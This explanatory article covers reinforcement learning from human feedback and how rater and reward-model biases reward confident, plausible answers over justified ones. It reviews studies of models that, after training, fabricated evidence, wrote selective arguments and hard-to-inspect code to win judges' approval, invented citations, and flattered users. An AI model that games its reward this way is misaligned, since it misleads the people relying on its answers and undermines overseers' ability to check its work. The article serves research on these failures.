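# Training language models with human feedback that rewards justification over plausible-sounding answers

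## How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the method widely known, and developers of chat models have used versions of it since, usually alongside newer techniques.

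Raters are paid to read model answers and choose between them. They can quickly see whether an answer is on topic and well organised, but checking whether its claims are true takes longer and may require knowledge they lack. A model can therefore earn good ratings with answers that only sound right. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding justification, meaning the steps, evidence, sources or stated assumptions that an answer gives to support its conclusion.

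### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with stray dates, legislation and fragments of web pages. Developers next train such a model on example answers so that it replies to questions, and then use human judgements to train it further.

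The pipeline for chat models took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the model. Each pair of answers in a ranking becomes one record, containing the prompt, the answer ranked higher and the answer ranked lower, so a ranking of nine answers produces 36 records. A collection of these records is called preference data.

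Raters often disagree. Any two contractors rating answers for OpenAI's training data made the same choice about 73% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) gave most tasks to three to five raters, who scored two answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Unless neither answer was valid, the raters then picked the better one on a six-step scale with no option for a tie and explained their choice in writing. Agreement on the raw choices was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then dropped outlying votes and the pairs on which raters stayed split, which raised agreement to 0.878. This makes the data more consistent, but raters can still agree on a wrong answer.

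The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer A, the gap is about 2.2, and if raters are evenly split, it is zero. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

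Training adjusts the reward model to minimise a loss, which for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the 60% case, the average loss per choice is 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.67 with a gap of 0.41. It rises to 0.98 with a gap of 2.2, because the model then gives a low probability to the four in ten choices that went the other way. Training therefore settles near 0.41. Real datasets hold only a few votes on each pair, and the reward model has to generalise from thousands of pairs to answers no rater has seen. It does this by learning whatever features tend to accompany the preferred answers.

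The language model in training is the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers also charge the policy for drifting. Write new(A) for the probability the policy gives to answer A, and start(A) for the probability it gave before this stage of training. The policy then maximises, on average,

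r(A) − β × ln(new(A) / start(A))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model writes A and B equally often in the 60% case, then with β at 1 the ideal policy writes A 1.5 times as often as B, which reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 58 times as often. A narrow majority among raters can thus become nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

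The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not depend on whether an answer is true. It only slows the drift, and with enough training the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and Lambert considers some of it unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model.

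### Training without a separate reward model, or without raters

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) cuts out the separate reward model. The exact solution above ties rewards to probabilities, so the gap between two scores can be rewritten as

β × ln(new(A) / start(A)) − β × ln(new(B) / start(B))

Substituting this expression for r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula lets the policy train directly on the recorded pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it uses the same preference data, so it doesn't correct for anything the raters missed.

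An AI judge can replace the human rater. Developers give a language model the prompt, the two answers and instructions for comparing them, and it returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs about a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI judgements have little noise but a lot of bias. For instance, models tend to favour their own answers. He seems to understate human bias on questions that raters cannot check, because many raters may make the same mistake.

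Some questions have a known answer, so responses can be scored without judging which one people would prefer. Lambert's example asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made such training prominent. Many developers who use it drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since a check against a known answer is harder to game than a learned score.

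The check still covers only the final number. A response that wrongly lists 1 and 9 as primes and omits 3 and 7 also arrives at 77 and earns the full reward. A process reward depends instead on whether the steps are sound, so it would penalize that list, but someone or something has to judge the steps. In a common version, people label individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a reward model learns to predict the labels.

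### Plausible, supported, correct and faithful

An answer can be plausible, supported, correct or faithfully justified, and these properties are easy to confuse. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives working definitions of the first two. It introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions with verbatim quotations from web pages. Raters marked an answer plausible if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation", and supported if the quoted evidence was enough, with no outside information, to convince them that the whole answer was true. A correct answer is true, and a faithful justification reports what led the model to its answer.

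One example question is how many people must be in a room before a shared birthday is more likely than not, assuming 365 equally likely birthdays. The plausibility ratings in the table are those a reader would give without checking anything.

| Sample answer | Plausible | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "183, because that is just over half of 365." | Yes | No | No |
| "Three. The handout you uploaded states that with three people a shared birthday is more likely than not." | No | Yes | No |
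| "23, because 23 is a prime number." | No | No | Yes |
| "23. The chance that all 23 birthdays differ is 365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365, about 49.3%. With 22 people it is still 52.4%." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer is a problem because the handout supports the claim but is itself wrong. GopherCite's raters were told not to mark a claim "supported" if they knew it was false, but that doesn't catch false claims they don't recognize. Menick and colleagues accept that a claim can have good evidence and still be false.

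Faithfulness has no column because readers cannot judge it from an answer's text alone. If the model halved 365, the first answer is a faithful account of a bad method. The fourth could be unfaithful, since a model might recall the number 23 from its training text and add the multiplication afterwards without changing the answer's wording. The GopherCite team did not try to guarantee that a quotation was the model's real reason for a claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the word post-rationalisation for citations that a model adds to fit what it already believed. In their tests of models from that period, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

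### What the rater's choice leaves out

Suppose a rater who has never met the birthday problem compares the first answer with the third. Choosing the first, 183, is sensible because the number looks about right and comes with a plausible-sounding reason. If nine in ten raters do the same, the fitted gap is 2.2 in favour of a false answer. Even the fourth answer might lose to the first if the rater skips the multiplication. In either case, the record would include only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, without the rater's reason.

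The central difficulty is that a rater's choice reflects only what the rater noticed, and the policy trains on that choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about the score fitted to such choices, which represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using. It adds that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach format and crude refusals but not subtle truthfulness. Lambert notes that the preferred answer may also be only the less bad of two wrong ones.

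More data corrects only some rater errors. Random errors shrink the gap in reward between two answers, but they average out over many comparisons. Errors that most raters share remain, and the reward model fits them just as it would fit a sound preference.

Human feedback can still make models more truthful. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from a text in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. One reason is probably that raters had the source text and could catch inventions more easily, though part of the gain may come from the example answers used in the first round of training. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's statements were true. They did not claim to have measured honesty, which would require comparing those statements with the model's beliefs.

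Designers who want to reward justification can change the pipeline in four places, and the instructions to raters are the easiest to change. OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI could have instructed them to put truthfulness, or visible support for an answer, first when producing the training data too.

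A label can record more than a preference. GopherCite's raters recorded which answer they preferred, whether each answer was plausible, and whether it was supported, and the reward model learned to predict all three judgements. Other labels apply to single steps or include the rater's written reasons.

The reward function assigns values to the labels. It can add reward for evidence that supports a claim, or subtract reward when a confident claim turns out to be false.

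The checker comes last. It may be a rater with more time and access to the sources, an AI judge applying a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria), a program that has the correct answer, or a model that grades proofs. The choice matters a great deal because a bonus for quoting sources will reward irrelevant quotations if the checker cannot distinguish passages that support the claim from those that only mention the same subject.

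## What raters reward when asked only which answer is better

Raters who are told only to pick the better answer must decide for themselves what "better" means, so researchers have had to infer their criteria. Some had one group of people look for faults in answers that another group had rated. Others varied an answer's wording to see how the ratings changed, or searched large sets of past choices for patterns.

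### Which faults lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected two kinds of judgement on the same 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models of that year wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, stating something false (a factuality error) and misreporting information from the request (an inconsistency). A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

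A Lasso regression then predicted the score from the errors, giving zero weight to errors that didn't help the prediction. Six error types kept some weight. Refusals lowered the predicted score most, while factuality and inconsistency errors lowered it much less. The other four types each appeared in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights are weak evidence of whether raters mind, for instance, harmful content.

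The low weight on factuality could mean that raters noticed false claims and forgave them, or that they never noticed them. The people marking errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, while the people giving scores did not. The regression also covers only the errors that crowdworkers marked, and a later experiment by the same authors suggests that crowdworkers missed most of the false claims.

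Even raters who were given a list of error types had trouble judging each one separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These should have lost marks for relevance but not for factuality, which the instructions told raters to judge regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then find errors to match.

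Raters also disliked refusals in other data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features that people can describe, and estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered that chance by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer often supplied the unsafe content. The votes recorded what visitors wanted, not whether an answer was sound. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show how much a false claim lowers an answer's chance of winning.

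### Assertive wording and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models an extra instruction that raters could not see. One version told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

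| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

In answers generated without a hidden instruction, crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate. The proportion was about a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. The two groups also ranked the styles in opposite orders by number of errors, with crowdworkers finding the fewest in assertive answers and the authors finding the most there. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

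The authors' own rates are rough. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five conditions, each condition had about 60 answers, and each rate rests on about 7 to 15 wrong answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could therefore be partly luck, but the gap between crowdworkers and authors is too large to be explained that way. Pay and time may explain some of that gap. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking both answers for a list of errors.

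A separate group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Assertive wording may earn higher scores, but the correlation could also arise because good answers come across as more assertive. The second explanation is made more likely by the fact that raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, since people are usually persuaded by an answer they find good.

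The hidden instructions offer a better test of cause, since the researchers changed the wording on purpose. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made some answers less useful. Command 52B normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, it produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin, followed by directions for making ordinary gin. A rater could reasonably mark that answer down without caring about its tone.

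These results come from crowdworkers and from models that are now three years old. More recent work suggests that skilled people miss errors too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged a language model's statements about what a piece of code should guarantee. They recognised correct statements much more reliably than incorrect ones. They took 123 seconds to reject an incorrect statement and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. They were about as confident in their wrong judgements as in their right ones, so a developer could not have used their confidence to find the bad labels. This supports Hosking and colleagues' finding about missed errors, though not their claim about assertive wording.

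Expertise can still affect ratings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 components of empathic writing, and the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them. This task differs in having no fact to look up, but it is another case of untrained raters being more lenient.

Signals of confidence also affect how people judge newer chatbots. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants generally judged answers slightly more favourably when they were shown with a high-confidence indicator. Once participants learned which answers were correct, their trust fell most sharply for wrong answers that had been shown with that indicator. Raters who produce preference data usually don't learn whether the answer they chose was right, so their labels would reflect the initial boost but not the later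 loss of trust.

### Raters penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis

A preference for confident answers could mean that raters like emphasis or dislike doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, separated the two by comparing plain, emphatic and hedged answers. For the capital of Mauritania, a plain answer is "It's Nouakchott", an emphatic one adds "I'm 100% certain", and a hedged one adds "I'm not sure, maybe".

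In one test, a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored the opening words of answers to 183 questions about capital cities. The openings, such as "I think it's", did not name a city. Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at four datasets used to train that reward model. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so raters showed no preference for emphasis. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. These differences are small, the texts also differed in other ways, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about what caused any particular choice.

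The reward model's scores imply a much stronger preference for plain openings over hedged ones than its training data did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap of 5.89 corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain opening. Part of the exaggeration may come from the test, since raters would not normally judge an opening without an answer.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive answers, because a text can sound assertive without saying "I'm certain". In a quiz game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A plain sentence already sounds confident, so a model gains little by adding emphasis and can avoid a penalty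 by leaving out its doubts.

It would help to tell raters not to mark down an answer for hedging when the evidence leaves real doubt, and not to assume that an unhedged claim has been checked. Telling them to ignore forceful language would help less, because the datasets show barely any preference for it.

Hedging is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so raters who can't check an answer have some reason to mark it down for hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-option questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. A test for bias against hedging therefore has to keep the answer the same and change only the hedge.

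*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared how five reward models score "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The models were OpenAssistant's and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard ranking. A capable reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

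The reward models did not follow that order. Hedging a correct answer made them 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. The drop was 9 points for the OpenAssistant model and 23 to 31 points for the newer ones. The older model wasn't necessarily fairer. It did no better than chance at telling ordinary correct solutions to school maths problems from wrong ones, so it probably had less accuracy to lose. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test, when both answers were wrong, the plain one usually outscored the hedged one.

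Fein and colleagues tested reward models, but Movva and colleagues studied human preferences and found that the effect of sounding certain depends on the subject and the audience. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. On Reddit, being definitive and unqualified raised it by 8 points. In PRISM, whose raters often discussed contested topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points. Those raters also disliked answers that declined to take a position, so they seem to have wanted answers that engaged with the topic while keeping some balance.

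A well-placed hedge can also help a rater. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had 210 people judge messages from a puzzle task. Adding hedges cut the messages' apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and people judged them less likely to be correct, but their ratings distinguished right messages from wrong ones better. The researchers had used the correct solutions to decide where to put the hedges. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, about as many messages carried hedges, but the hedges fell on errors less accurately and the ratings showed no similar improvement. Rewarding hedges everywhere would therefore also be a mistake, since a model could earn the reward by hedging every answer.

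### Where reward models depart from people

Trained reward models have some preferences that raters do not share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and raters using pairs of answers edited to differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them.

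For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority vote decided each pair. Most were crowdworkers who had passed a screening test, but the authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those concerned language-processing research. Four reward models trained on the same preference dataset also scored the pairs.

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, so people clearly disliked jargon and the reward models had almost no preference. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the authors did. Vague answers are a particular problem when trying to reward justification, because they mention many considerations without saying anything specific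 enough to check.

The result was different for lists and agreement, where reward models and people had similar preferences. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The two also chose the more agreeable version at similar rates. But three chatbots acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half for people. A developer who replaced raters with these judges would have rewarded flattery more.

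Endorsing a false claim is different from having an agreeable tone. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could otherwise score correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward model then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The training data partly explain the preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies qualities that raters value, such as detail or knowledge of the subject. When Bharadwaj and colleagues separated jargon from those qualities, people preferred answers without it, but the reward models could not learn this distinction from the original choices. If a reward model fitted the 54.4% exactly and the penalty coefficient β were 0.1, the ideal policy would write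 the jargon version nearly six times as often as an otherwise equal plain one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. A few hundred to a thousand such pairs per feature were enough to change the scores. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, though the size of the gain for jargon is uncertain (95% interval 2.9 to 31.1). Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose slightly for lists and agreement, and all three changes could be due to chance. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

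The new pairs teach a reward model that a feature is bad, but not when it might be appropriate. They also add the feature to answers that had already lost for other reasons. The experiment did not include training a policy on the corrected reward models, so it does not show whether a chatbot's answers would improve.

Fein and colleagues corrected the penalty on hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The average hedging penalty for each model dropped to within 4 points of zero, and mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 remained at 70.1%. The same method couldn't fix the tendency to agree with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement when users were right.

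Earlier efforts to remove reward models' preference for long answers show that the correction can make them penalise length instead. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct maths solutions to explain each step more thoroughly, which made them nearly three times as long. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the shorter correct solutions above wrong ones 49.5% of the time, and the longer versions 83.7% of the time. For a newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had curated its training data to remove the preference for long answers, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Some of the added text was probably padding, but a reward model that penalises length this heavily could also train a policy to leave out steps a reader needs to check its answer.

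## Whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing

Because raters miss many errors, a model trained on their ratings might learn to win approval for wrong answers. It might still become more accurate, since correct answers usually win more approval than wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that training increased approval without improving accuracy. A later re-examination of their code found that on one of the tasks the model had almost no chance of becoming more accurate.

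### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

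The training rewards were easier-to-obtain substitutes for these standards. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the policy with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, collected in an earlier study of debate. The general one was trained on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

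In a pilot study on programming, people checked each program by writing two or three simple tests. To approximate human judgment, the researchers therefore rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Passing the full set of tests correlated less closely with human verdicts, at 0.49.

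The policies were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, small models with 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. Their verdicts were not used in training.

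### Approval rose while accuracy hardly moved

In all three settings, training raised the share of answers that judges approved but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows the rise in approval, how often judges gave the wrong verdict, and how often they accepted a wrong answer (the false positive rate).

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
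|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting, 23.5 in the second and 18.3 in the third. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

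Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. More than 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes with the trained model, so the averages weren't due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it rests on so few programmers.

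### Better arguments for wrong answers

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with long quotations giving precise sums that open access would add to national economies. A judge accepted the answer because of these statistics. Wen and colleagues classify them as fabricated, but even genuine figures about national economies would not show that publishers gain.

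Some of the trained model's quotations were real but selective, so even a judge who looked them up would find it hard to tell that they were misleading. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and judges noticed the switch.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to inspect. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately), more tangled control flow, and fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first. In one case, both models wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests, and a judge found its mistake by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the judge couldn't follow the code and wrote three tests instead, all of which the program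 passed.

### What the code of the reading experiment showed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first set out to build on this work. When they ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward, the reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. Oddly, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

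A possible reason is that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. A perfect reader who guessed on those questions would get about 56–57% right. The original policy's accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. Because there was so little accuracy to gain, its failure to improve is weak evidence that it favored persuasion over accuracy.

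The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could only score how good the argument sounded.

In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. New prompts marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

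This large reversal came from several changes at once. A further run kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story seems to account for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues defined it, even though the information was still missing. This undercuts their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment.

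Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern. It excludes a policy that earns more approval while its accuracy stays flat, which is what Wen and colleagues reported.

The corrected run shows that training on ratings can improve accuracy when the story is available. The corrected policy was still wrong 28% of the time, however, and because the re-examination did not include human judges, nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Training on ratings may therefore make the remaining errors more persuasive even as it reduces their number.

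Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reading setting, whose reward model had the same blind spot, or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the policy received most descriptions in full, and a correct program would normally pass the two easy tests. The programming result is therefore better evidence that training on a weak check can produce errors that people miss, despite having few judges.

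### Was limited information a bug or the point?

Wen and colleagues replied to Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's limited information was part of the design. A reward model without the article stands in for real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They also said that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that developers without the largest computing budgets may have to do it. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, because they had neither rewarded deception directly nor prompted the model to deceive.

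The reply works better for the reward model than for the policy. A rater who can't check the source is a realistic problem, and an experiment on weak supervision has to include one. Cutting the policy's story simulates a writer who has to argue about a text they haven't read, and it removes the honest way of earning a reward. This can happen in practice, but a competent developer would try to avoid it.

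Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentioned these limits. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table what each model saw.

In the original experiment, Wen and colleagues also trained versions on true correctness, which helps separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them, and judges often marked themselves unsure. Rewarding only the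 outcome therefore avoided much of the persuasion but didn't produce useful justification.

Together, the two sets of results suggest that a policy learns to persuade when it has to argue for answers it can't ground and the judge rewarding it can't check them. Access to the source makes accuracy a workable way to earn reward, so a policy can learn to be accurate instead.

Neither team varied only the judge's access to the full story. To measure its effect, researchers would need to give the policy the full story every time, give the reward model the story only half the time, and then have people with limited time judge the wrong answers. This would be closer to ordinary practice, where the model often has the relevant document and the rater hasn't read it.

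### Evidence from released models

Ordinary released models offer a more realistic setting, though researchers have less control over their training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models after later stages of training. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters and answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for the later versions.

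Asking for citations increased fabrication in the later versions but not in the original three base models, and the two groups' responses to the request differed by 47.8 percentage points. Prompts that asked for an answer of similar length without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The increase in invented references could have occurred because training rewarded answers for looking well sourced, or because it taught the models to follow instructions, including ones they couldn't carry out honestly. A base model that ignores a request for references has little opportunity to invent them. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest on questions where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The study's conclusion on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because establishing the cause would require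 changing the reward during training. The study also didn't measure whether people believed the citations, only whether they existed.

### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, but attribute it to training on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from paid raters' judgements.

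The main difference is that developers have more control over paid raters than over users. They can give raters sources, instructions and time, and can check their work. Users click a thumbs-up or a heart if they feel like it, and don't have to verify anything first. The general reward model in the disputed experiment falls in between, since it learned from visitors to a public website. Chandna and colleagues' rerun used that kind of reward model, so it is not a clean test of paid raters' feedback either.

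The best-known failure is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it had become unreliable. The withdrawal alone does not show which part of the training caused this, but experiments at Meta show how users' reactions can push a model toward flattery.

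Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a message a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained models on its score combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live traffic. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward.

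Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

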